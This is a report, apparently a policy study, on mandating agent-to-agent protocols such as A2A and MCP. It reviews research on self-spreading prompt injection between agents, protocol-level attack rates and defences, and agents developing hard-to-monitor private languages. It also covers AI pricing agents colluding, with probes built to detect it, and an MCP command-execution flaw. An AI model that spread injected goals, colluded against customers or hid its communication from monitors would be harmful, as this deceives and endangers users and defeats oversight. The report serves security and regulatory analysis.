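A government that wants any two agents to understand each other could let them work out a message format instead of prescribing one. This is the idea behind Agora, which Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*.

Agora specifies very little in advance. Two agents that have not communicated before start in ordinary language. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they negotiate a protocol document, which describes the message format and the meaning of each field in plain text. Each agent can then have its language model write a short program to handle these messages, so it doesn't have to call the model every time. If the program fails, the agents go back to ordinary language.

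Every later message includes the document's hash, a short code computed from its text, and addresses where the recipient can download the document. Changing the document would change the hash, so the recipient can check that it has the right version. No central body has to approve or number the formats, and other agents can reuse them.

In one demonstration, a tour company's agent repeatedly asked a weather agent for forecasts. The two agents agreed that each request would contain a place and a date, and each reply would contain the temperature, the rainfall and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating this format and writing the programs to handle it cost 4.3 cents, compared with 2 cents for each exchange in ordinary language. If running the programs costs almost nothing, the agreement saves money by the third exchange.

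Marro and colleagues then ran 1,000 requests through a network of 100 agents, which cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in ordinary language. The dollar amounts are out of date because the models were from 2024, and the comparison favoured Agora because the alternative used ordinary language for everything. The saving came from replacing calls to a model with simple programs. A fixed standard with well-defined fields for weather or hotel rooms could save as much without any negotiation, so Agora's advantage is for tasks that nobody has standardized.

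Negotiation also takes time and can go wrong. ANP has a similar feature, and the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) warns that negotiating before every exchange would be enormously expensive. It recommends that agents save and reuse the results, but leaves open how to give agents a reason to share those results.

Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, tested negotiated formats in a harder setting, though without Agora's software. Two agents with models from different companies had to bargain over a purchase with five terms. Some pairs bargained in English, some first negotiated a compressed notation, and others received a ready-made one. In the main comparison, the agents agreed on a notation in 121 of 135 conversations but settled the purchase in only 9. In a third of the conversations, no acceptable deal existed, so failing to agree was the right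 outcome. The conversations with a negotiated notation cost about half as much as those in English, mainly because they broke off sooner.

Compression itself seems to have hurt the agents. Negotiation may not have caused the failures, since the agents given a ready-made notation did no better and completed none of their 112 purchases. The agents ran small models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and those using English often missed available deals too. Stronger models might cope well. The experiment shows that two agents can agree on how to communicate and still fail at the task, which is also a risk with a mandated format.

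### Reading a format that agents made up

Negotiated formats make an outside inspector's job harder, because the inspector would need the right key to the notation in each conversation. In Lee's experiment, agents agreed on a notation in 285 conversations across all the pairs of models, and none of the notations matched the one he would have supplied.

Agora at least produces such a key. Each message includes a hash that identifies a plain-text protocol document. An inspector who has both can read the message, perhaps more easily than free text, because the document defines every field. But agents decide where to store their documents, and if the only copies disappear, outsiders may be unable to interpret a message such as "3, 14, 0". A regulator could allow negotiation but require agents to deposit each document in a public archive. That would keep most of Agora's flexibility and let inspectors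 interpret the messages, provided that agents followed their own documents.

Agents can also develop a private language without writing it down. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handled a simulated emergency with a limit on how much they could write. When they could also review each round afterwards, some of the more capable models developed new languages. These languages had their own grammar, and newly arrived agents could learn them. The researchers considered them hard enough to decipher to be a concern for monitoring.

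*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how agents that limit their communication tend to send short, compressed messages, which people find hard to read and debug. Mandating A2A wouldn't prevent this, because its text fields accept any language. Requiring agents to write messages people can understand would address the problem more directly, and the requirement could apply to every protocol.

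### Finding the step that went wrong

When a job passes through several agents and fails, an investigator wants to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tests whether language models can identify both. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest single step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

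Suppose a traveller asks for a room from 14 March, a travel agency's agent passes the date on as 15 March, and the hotel's agent books the 15th. The hotel's agent produced the wrong booking, but the agency's agent made the decisive error.

The researchers had models read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving the portion to search. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and only 14.2% for naming the right step. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are an early baseline and don't measure what current models can do.

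The logs were also more complete than those an investigator would usually get from several companies, since they included every agent's messages. Finding the error was still hard. Collecting the records is therefore only part of an audit, as regulators of share trading also found.

The definition of a decisive error also makes such errors hard to confirm, because someone has to correct the step and run the rest of the job again. A developer can do this with her own agents, but an investigator would need each company's cooperation. Even then, the hotel's agent might answer differently the second time.

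### What a common log would add

In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what a protocol contributes to the record. They built the same system twice, once on MCP and once on A2A. One agent coordinated the work, another turned a written description into a software design, and two more checked the design for errors of form and meaning.

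The A2A version needed about 50% more code than the MCP version (1,898 lines against 1,255), but it kept track of long-running tasks and let an agent pause to ask a question. On MCP, the developers would have had to build both features themselves. A2A's task and context identifiers also stayed the same throughout the job, so the team could reconstruct the full history of messages and results.

Neither protocol had built-in tracing or an identifier for a whole collaboration, and both versions relied on an outside monitoring tool. One team controlled all four agents, so it could easily keep the identifiers constant. In a chain of separate companies, each agent can open a new task with its own identifier, so an investigator would need a rule for joining the records, like the linked order numbers in the securities audit trail.

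None of these experiments isolates the effect of a common protocol on tracing failures. Predoaia and colleagues compared features without measuring how well anyone found errors. Zhang and colleagues did measure this, but they didn't vary the protocol. A direct test would record the same failures once in a single format and once in several, then compare how often investigators found the step that caused the failure. Until someone runs that test, the case for an auditing benefit rests on reasoning about what the records contain.

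A2A's records would be most useful for showing which agent logged in to which, what each one sent, and when a task changed state. In the example of the wrong date, an investigator with the messages from both the traveller and the agency could see the 14th become the 15th. A common format would let her software line up the two messages automatically. To order events across companies reliably, she would also need their clocks to agree, which a message format can't ensure.

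Authority is harder to establish because A2A doesn't carry the user's identity or the limits on her permission along a delegation chain, as the formal analyses found. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a separate security protocol for agents, A2A also lacks a standard identity for the agent itself. A mandate could require both, which would probably help investigators more than requiring a common message format.

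Because A2A hides the remote agent's workings, investigators can use a message log to find where an error happened, but not always why. If the hotel's agent received the right date and booked the wrong one, they could trace the error to the hotel's system. That may be enough to decide which company should pay for the traveller's lost night, but the hotel's engineers would need their own records to prevent the same error.

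*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for AI in research, treats recording prompts, decisions and tool calls as a solved problem, and what an adequate record must contain as the open question. For science, it calls for a record that ties each decision to the data, tools and model versions behind it. A regulator could require hotels and travel agencies to keep similar records privately and hand them over after a serious failure. Companies could do this whatever protocol their agents used.

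Even a complete record can leave the cause of a failure in dispute when the problem lies in what a message means. If the traveller asked for "somewhere quiet near the conference" and got a room above a bar next door, every agent might have passed her words on exactly. An investigator would have to decide whether the hotel's agent had weighed "quiet" and "near" badly or the request had been too vague. A standard with a field for the maximum noise level would settle that case, but no standard can have a field for everything a traveller might care about.

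## Experiments on attacks and collusion between agents

Free text makes agents' messages hard to audit and lets an attacker's instructions pass from one agent to the next. If a dishonest hotel takes over a traveller's agent by prompt injection, that agent may repeat the instructions to every agent it deals with afterwards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attack can spread this way from another organisation to a company's agents, along a route the company can't see or control. A mandate would open more of these routes. It might also make each attack more likely to succeed, depending on whether attacks exploit the protocol or only the language that all these agents read.

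### The first simulated outbreaks

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built small teams of agents. One agent read an email, PDF or web page, and the others planned, summarised and edited. The document contained a hidden instruction for each agent to do something harmful and pass the instruction on. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the team's conversation than when they saw all of it, because a single agent that resisted could stop the instruction from reaching the rest. Instructions that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent.

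Another simulation modeled a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the attack reached every agent by about the fifth turn in a town of 10 and by about the eleventh in a town of 50. It spread this way only when it also distorted how agents ranked their memories by importance. Without that distortion, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

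*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs and could remember images. A specially crafted image given to one agent infected nearly all the others within 27 to 31 rounds.

Their model of the outbreak has two main quantities. One is β, the chance that an infected agent infects the agent it questions, and the other is γ, the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Only half of the agents ask questions in each round, so an infected agent infects at most β/2 others per round on average. The outbreak therefore dies out if

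β ≤ 2γ.

If β is greater than 2γ, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, three-quarters of the agents end up infected. Raising γ to 0.4 would end the outbreak.

A larger network takes only slightly longer to infect. If every attempt succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. By the same formula, joining four separate networks of equal size into one would add only about three rounds to the attack, but a single infected agent could then spread the attack to all four.

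All one million agents in the simulation ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so the image had to work on only that model. The simulation therefore tested a monoculture of models and included no competing protocols. Both 2024 studies used models that are now long out of date.

### Newer models

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could persuade each other to adopt and spread a new goal. Six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had the goal from the start. To find a message that spread well, the researchers had a language model rewrite that agent's instructions many times and kept the most successful versions.

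The goal spread much less when the infected agent could write to only one other agent, which could then write to the rest, than when the infected agent could write to all five. A goal of AI dominance over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Infected agents sometimes discussed isolating or "purging" the ones that hadn't joined them.

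A second experiment linked agents in a chain. Two agents talked briefly, then lost their memory of the conversation and kept only what they had written to their files. Some messages asked agents to take actions ranging from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's documents. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 here, despite its resistance in the coding project. Sonnet 4.6 was again immune.

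Agents that copied the message into the file that sets their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. At the 55% rate, the infection grows if each infected agent meets at least two new agents, because each then infects more than one on average.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's standing instructions, made the agent almost completely immune. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop messages to get past it, and some warned agents persuaded infected partners to delete the message. The attack also failed on a simulated social network, where agents trusted strangers less and the message got lost among unrelated posts. Only a version that included ordinary malware spread there, with moderate success on one model. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but limited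 at present.

The experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had worse results with newer models. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could not contact each other. The people exchanged reports and other files, which their assistants read and wrote. Each run had 3 to 12 assistants and started with one infected file.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs with at least four infections in a row | Chance of infection on reading an infected file |
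|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% |

In larger runs with 30 assistants and three infected files, the attack reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, so clearing an assistant's memory wouldn't have ended the outbreak.

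Some models were much harder to attack. The researchers needed 4,002 trial jobs to develop a successful attack on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main results depend on assistants being able to send files to the attacker's server, so limiting assistants to a list of approved destinations would block this version of the attack. A simple program that screened memories before an assistant saved them caught every infected one, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

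### How much the protocol contributes

The assistants in those experiments used no agent-to-agent protocol. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also reports an attack that spread across three agent frameworks in a laboratory. A common language seems to be enough for an attack to spread. Keeping agents on separate protocols would therefore not reliably stop an attack that can travel in a file or pass through a gateway.

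A badly designed protocol can make attacks more likely to succeed. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran the same attacks on agents using the same tools with and without MCP. Overall, attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it. The gap was widest for attacks that began in one tool and spread to another, which succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it.

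They blame MCP's lack of boundaries between tool servers, which lets text from one server influence what the agent does with another. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with a single server, which the attacker controlled, and 78.3% of the time with five servers, one of them hostile. Blocking all data flow between servers cut the success rate of attacks that spread between them from 61.3% to 8.7%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. Asking the user to approve each transfer was a compromise. With it, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of tasks.

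The experiment used 2024 models and an early version of MCP, and it didn't cover messages between agents, but it is still the most direct evidence that a protocol can make the text it carries more dangerous. It also suggests that a protocol can reduce that danger. When an extension checked servers' claims, authenticated messages and asked permission before data crossed between servers, 12.4% of attacks succeeded, less than half the rate without MCP. A mandate would require everyone to use whichever of these designs it specified.

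Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a similar idea on messages between agents. They tried 50 versions of each of 14 attacks on a system of six agents that processed financial documents. When each message carried a signature and a record of its origin and earlier contributors, the success rate of attacks sent between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. Both rates are the highest among three 2024 models. Signing had no effect on instructions that arrived through a tool, which still succeeded 43% of the time.

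The attacker in this experiment controlled documents and data but not the agents. Signatures would probably help much less between companies, because a dishonest company, such as a hotel, has a valid key and can sign a malicious message. Combining signatures with filters, limits on each agent's tools and a monitor for unusual traffic reduced the success rate across all attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. Together, these defences added about a quarter of a second to a five-second job. An attacker who adapted to them might succeed more often than the fixed set of attacks did.

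A protocol can also label where text came from. Lee and Tiwari added a marker to agents' replies so that the next agent could tell those replies from a user's instructions. The marker wasn't enough by itself, but it worked well alongside other defences. An agent could use A2A's field for the sender's role similarly, though the receiving model would still have to act on it.

### Replacing free text with fixed fields

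If attacks spread mainly through language, the obvious remedy is to allow less of it. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested this on an email assistant, starting with 22,899 attacks that had worked on older models. GPT-5 mini resisted 97% of them without any extra defence, leaving 649 that still worked.

The researchers then made the assistant turn each email into a form with labelled fields before acting on it. Of the 649 attacks, 92 (14%) still succeeded. The form included a summary and a list of things to do, and both could contain an attacker's instructions. The researchers also tried dividing the job between two agents. One read the emails but couldn't send any, and the other could send emails but saw only the first agent's summary. Only two attacks succeeded against this setup, and none did when the researchers combined the two methods.

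A standard message format with free-text fields is therefore a modest defence, and limiting what each agent can do is a better one. A company can divide powers among its agents without anyone else having to change protocol. Cheng and Tsao work for a security vendor and didn't test attacks designed to survive the summary.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that removes nearly all the free text from the messages an agent receives. In the travel experiment, a user's assistant planned a trip with a travel company's agent, which sometimes tried to manipulate the assistant. A language model converted each incoming message into fields such as room type, price per night and cancellation policy. An ordinary program then checked every value against a list of allowed values or a required type, and deleted anything that didn't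 fit. It also replaced hotel names with codes such as "hotel_3", since a name could contain an instruction.

With GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate of these attacks fell from 55% to 1%. For attempts to extract private information, the success rate fell from 89% to 21%, and to 8% when the researchers also blurred the user's personal data, for example by giving the assistant an age group instead of an age. The plans were about as good as before, and sometimes better. The method also worked for insurance and buying property.

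This is the strongest experimental support for standardizing what agents can say to each other. But each area of business needed its own list of fields, with 112 to 217 entries, and A2A has no such lists. A false price would also pass, because the program checks only that a price is a number.

The user's side did the converting alone, so the travel company's agent could keep writing ordinary sentences in any protocol. This protection doesn't require a law, but regulators could help by publishing field lists for common kinds of business so that companies don't each have to make their own.

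### Shared models and shared mistakes

Having several protocols instead of one gives little protection against a malicious sentence if the agents run similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and later studies measure how similar different models' mistakes are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Excluding questions that either model answers correctly keeps two accurate models from seeming similar just because both are usually right. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The models' errors were correlated, and more strongly when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same architecture. Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

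Buying models from different companies doesn't ensure variety either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. A regulator who measured a market's diversity by counting providers would therefore overestimate it.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI traders in simulated financial markets. When the traders received misleading information, tracking error was five to seven times as high as in a market with only random noise. The study also found that models' ability had more effect on whether they failed together than which company made them. Two highly capable models from different companies failed together more than two weak models from the same company. This partly conflicts with *Correlated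 Errors*, which found that a common developer matters. The two studies used very different tasks, but both found that better models tend to make more similar mistakes.

Wrong answers are only indirect evidence about attacks, and models' vulnerabilities varied more in the experiments on attacks that spread between agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each model needed its own attack. In *Mind Viruses*, messages developed on Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash but failed completely on Sonnet 4.6. A mixture of models would have slowed those outbreaks. However, companies often train smaller models on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that this can pass on the larger model's weaknesses.

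Suppose agents are split evenly among four protocols, and 80% of the agents on each protocol run models from the same family. A flaw in one protocol would expose a quarter of all agents, while a malicious message that works on that model family could affect 80%. If a mandate moved every agent to one protocol, a flaw in it would expose all of them, and the malicious message could still affect 80%.

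In the earlier variance model, where protocol flaws were the only danger, the mandate more than tripled expected harm, from 0.0144 to 0.05 a year. If attackers also find a sentence that works on the common model family one year in five, that adds 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128 with or without the mandate. The mandate then raises the total from about 0.142 to 0.178, an increase of a quarter. These numbers are again invented, but the more alike the models are, the less the choice of protocol matters.

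Similar models are also poor at catching each other's errors. If a travel agency's agent reviews a booking that the traveller's agent made, the two may miss the same mistake. Reid and colleagues also describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* raises the possibility of requiring companies to disclose where their models come from. An Agent Card could carry this information, and a regulator could then measure how concentrated the market is. Putting it there would also help an attacker find every agent with the same weakness, so a confidential register might be safer.

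### Collusion between AI sellers

Agents can also work against customers without an attacker. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on an experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which two AI sellers repeatedly set prices for competing products. The sellers couldn't send messages and saw only past prices and sales, but they could still reach prices above the competitive level.

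This kind of coordination breaks down easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of AI sellers, all of which valued future profits highly.

| Number of sellers | Price above the competitive benchmark |
|---|---|
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Differences between sellers also weakened collusion. When only one seller took future profits into account, prices were 10% above the benchmark. When a language model competed with a simpler program that learned prices by trial and error, the two couldn't keep prices high, because the simpler program couldn't interpret the model's price changes as an offer to cooperate.

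These results partly support a common protocol. If it let a traveller's agent get quotes from ten hotels instead of three, the hotels' agents might find it harder to keep prices high. The benefit would be smaller if most hotels used the same model, and it could disappear if the protocol also let the hotels' agents negotiate with each other.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested the effect of letting LLM sellers message each other. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and trades happen when the prices meet. Sellers tried to coordinate much more often when they could exchange messages. They asked for prices above the competitive level, and their prices became more similar over 30 rounds. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for prices above that level after the first ten rounds, though they still showed some tendency to cooperate.

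The sellers that communicated made less total profit than the others, though towards the end they became better at turning high asking prices into profit. They were willing to collude but not especially good at it. Newer models might be better at colluding, and a real market runs for much longer than 30 rounds.

This experiment compared sellers that had a communication channel with sellers that had none. It therefore supports the claim that a standard makes collusion easier, but only for sellers that couldn't already reach each other through gateways, email or a shared protocol.

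*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes reducing the risk of collusion by limiting messages to what a task requires, filtering free text, and using one-off interactions in which agents can't see each other's choices, as with sealed bids. It does not test these measures. The experiments by Abdelnabi and colleagues don't show whether restricting messages would prevent collusion, because the assistant in them wasn't cooperating with the sender of the hostile message. Two colluding agents would be cooperating, and they could give a private meaning to any remaining field, as the airlines did with ticket dates.

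None of these studies ran a proper test, which would give the same AI sellers free text in one market and fixed fields in another, then compare prices. Nor did any compare a market with one protocol to a market with several protocols and gateways.

### Detecting collusion

An auditor who reads agents' messages may find nothing suspicious in them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) examined an experiment in which agents judged each other's work over several rounds. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something that counted as collusion, such as accepting work it should have rejected. Agents stated any reasoning about collusion in only two of those rounds. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agents were colluding deliberately or just judging badly.

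*Colosseum* (2026) therefore recommends examining what agents do as well as what they say. Its method estimates what would have happened if some agents had acted differently, and attributes the lost value to the group that caused it. For hotels, an auditor might compare two agents' quotes with those they would have given if they were competing. That requires a good estimate of the competitive price, which economists struggled to work out in the airline case.

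The interpretability study instead trained small programs, called probes, to recognise collusion from a model's internal activity. It rated them by how reliably they scored colluding cases above honest ones. The study notes that a good score on this measure doesn't show how a detector performs when false alarms must be very rare. When few false alarms were allowed, checking an interaction once wasn't enough. The agents in the main tests had been told to collude, so it is unclear whether the probes would recognise collusion that arose without instruction.

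False alarms matter because most negotiations are honest. Suppose 100 of a million booking negotiations involve collusion, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 95 real cases and about 10,000 honest negotiations.

The study suggests collecting evidence over many interactions instead. Suppose a weak detector flags 30% of colluding exchanges and 5% of honest ones, and each exchange is independent. If an inspector investigated only pairs of agents with at least 10 flags in 50 exchanges, the inspector would catch about 96% of colluding pairs and wrongly suspect about one honest pair in 6,000. Colluders could reduce their risk of being caught by cheating only occasionally.

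Collecting evidence this way requires records that identify the same two agents each time they meet. A standard with a common identity system and log format would make that easier, which would help with detecting collusion. But probes examine a model's internal activity, which message logs don't contain and only whoever runs the model can record. A competition authority that wanted to use probes on the agents of two rival hotels would need access to both models, and a law about message formats wouldn't provide it.

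## The record of deployed agent systems

Experiments can show that an attack works, but regulators need the record of systems in use to learn how often anyone tries it outside a laboratory. MCP has been in wide use long enough to have such a record. A2A is newer and seems to run in far fewer places, despite its many backers.

### Supporters and users

By April 2026 the Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations that supported A2A, up from more than 50 a year earlier, though some of them may not run it. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, had built A2A into their cloud platforms, where customers can use it but may not. The foundation also reported live deployments in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, but didn't say how many.

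Other counts are much lower. In a November picture caption, Rijo says 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. That figure depends on which firms he counted and what he counted as use. Even if the 22 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 10% to 43%. Rijo writes for the online advertising trade, so his firms may not be typical.

In *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, Dougherty (2026), a developer, recommends the a2a protocol but also reports that few people use it, even though Microsoft, Google and LangChain support it in their tools for building agents. He adds that the most advanced teams of agents still run on a single machine.

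Two surveys looked for Agent Cards on the public Internet. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) checked a catalogue with 22,341 entries and found 65 organisations that published a card. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 cards, about one per 116,000 domains.

| What was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
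| Organisations that support A2A | More than 150 | Linux Foundation, April 2026 |
| AI firms that use A2A | 5 of 22 | Rijo, November 2026 |
| Organisations with a public Agent Card | 65 of 22,341 | API Evangelist, August 2026 |
| Web domains with a public Agent Card | 310 of 36.1 million | Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, November 2026 |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Many companies endorse A2A or sell products that include it. Some run it on private networks or with chosen partners, where neither survey would find it. Very few publish an agent that a stranger can look up and call, the way the traveller's agent finds and calls the hotel's. A mandate today would therefore mostly regulate traffic that doesn't exist yet. The rules would be easy to change now, but there is little experience to base them on.

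Software that follows the A2A specification could read only ten of the 65 agent cards that API Evangelist found. The others had fields in the wrong form or weren't at the standard address. A2A has a good testing kit, but organisations get no feedback when they publish a card, so they may never learn of a mistake. Organisations with otherwise well-run interfaces were more likely to get the card wrong, because they had published early and hadn't heard about the problem since. A legal duty to use A2A wouldn't fix this unless somebody also tested the cards.

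New protocols keep appearing. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, describes the summer 2026 launch of Agentic Resource Discovery, a specification by authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face for finding agents and tools. She points out that whoever controls how services are found can influence which ones are easy to find. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told her the field was in a "land grab".

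### One design choice in every MCP library

In April 2026 OX Security disclosed a flaw shared by all of MCP's official libraries. The company had found it the previous November, according to Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic's MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim*.

An application that uses MCP often runs its tools on the same machine. To start a tool, the application gives the MCP library a command. The library runs the command, then exchanges messages with the new program through standard input and output (stdio). The library doesn't check what the command does. If the command starts something other than an MCP tool, the library returns an error, but only after the command has run.

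This does no harm when the application's developer wrote the command. But some products take it from users or a downloaded settings file. An attacker can then run any program on the machine, and may be able to read its databases, passwords and chat histories.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists the MCP libraries for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust among those affected. FastMCP and LangChain's adapter, two popular packages built on MCP, passed commands along unchanged, so products that used them inherited the behaviour. Having separate libraries in four languages gave no extra protection against this flaw because they all copied the same design.

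The number of systems at risk is uncertain. OX cites 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in total. Downloads are a poor measure because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Some products that use the libraries are also not vulnerable. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, checked his own team's MCP server and found that it never starts other programs, so an attacker has no command to change.

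OX's tests are better evidence than its totals. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms that had paying customers. Nine of the eleven MCP marketplaces they tried accepted a harmless test entry that could have been malicious. In the coding editor Windsurf, hostile text on a web page could make the AI put a new command in its own MCP settings, and the command then ran without further action by the user.

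### Whose fault it was

OX asked Anthropic to fix the libraries, and Anthropic declined. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic told OX, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", because a user has to approve the change to the settings. LangChain also said the behaviour was expected. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reported that Anthropic had made no public statement, so outsiders know its position mostly through OX.

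Anthropic's answer makes sense for a coding assistant on someone's own laptop, but less so for a public website, where the user who approves the command may be the attacker. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, let visitors change these settings without logging in, and OX found more than 915 copies on the open Internet.

Smimite nevertheless blames products like LangFlow. He argues that the library trusts the application to supply a safe command, and that the fault lies with applications that take one from a stranger. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO similarly argued that stdio is no more dangerous than the ordinary commands programmers use to install software. OX replied to this kind of argument that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't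 each be expected to spot the same trap.

Both sides have a point, and a safer default would have taken little effort. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes that developers either list the permitted commands in advance or set an option that openly labels the feature as dangerous. The list would have to cover whole commands. Another product, Flowise, already restricted which programs users could start, and OX bypassed that restriction in one step.

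Anthropic instead updated its security guidance to advise caution with stdio and make developers responsible for using it safely, which left the makers of each product to do the repairs. Of the ten affected products OX lists, LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had patches, and Upsonic had a warning. For the other six, OX recorded only that it had reported the problem. OX had not changed the list by August, so some of those six may have been repaired since. LangFlow's maintainers took more than two months to acknowledge the report.

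Everyone agreed that the library was at fault for Heartbleed, and its maintainers fixed it. In this case, the maintainers of the shared code disagreed with OX, which reported the problem, about whether there was anything to fix. Under a mandate, a company that sided with OX couldn't switch to another protocol, so the law would have to specify who can order a repair when the maintainers refuse.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) coordinate fixes for problems they accept as flaws. Under their *Security Policy*, whoever receives a report about one official library checks whether the others have the same problem, so that the maintainers can release all the fixes together. Many MCP vulnerabilities, according to the policy, come from patterns that several libraries share. The policy also warns that stdio "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't confine the program it starts.

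No attacks using the stdio flaw had been confirmed when Patch Day Alert wrote about it, but attackers did exploit other flaws in two of the same products. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) counts 18 published vulnerabilities in LangFlow since 2024, four of which are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many AI providers, had a database flaw that attackers could use without logging in, and a break-in there exposes the customer's keys for every provider. The exploited flaws did not come from the design of MCP, and a different protocol wouldn't have prevented them.

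### Servers that anyone can call

Owners have put many MCP servers on the Internet without a login, though these servers were meant to run on one machine or inside a company. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes that MCP's specification doesn't require a login. To count such servers, researchers typically collect candidates from search engines for Internet-connected devices and send each one MCP's opening message. They keep only those that reply correctly, as in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026).

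Counts of publicly accessible MCP servers vary widely. In May 2026 Censys, which scans the whole Internet, found 12,520 that accepted connections without credentials, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by the same month. The larger figure may include servers that require a login, or several addresses for the same server.

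In a smaller, more detailed study over four rounds in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 live servers and tested 414 of them with simulated attacks.

- 91.8% of the tested servers didn't use OAuth, the login system that MCP recommends. Some may have had another kind of login.
- He found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. They included ways to read a server's database and to make a server fetch data from inside its owner's private network.
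- Across the confirmed servers, he counted 687 tools that could run system commands without any access control.
- Of the 464 servers he confirmed in the third round, 41.6% had gone three days later.

The last figure suggests that many of these servers were experiments that people put up for a few days. They could still do damage if they held real passwords, but they may not be typical of the servers companies rely on.

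The OAuth figure matters more for a mandate because it shows what people tend to do with a safeguard that a specification leaves optional. A2A is stricter about checking credentials, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that the login fields on its Agent Card are optional, so an operator can publish an agent that requires no login. Dougherty warns that demonstrations and beginners' guides often leave the login out. A law that required A2A as written would probably leave many agents open to strangers, but one that required a login could be enforced with the kind of scan Padilla ran.

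The problem extends beyond protocols. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that 294,000 Internet addresses exposed at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025.

### Moltbook

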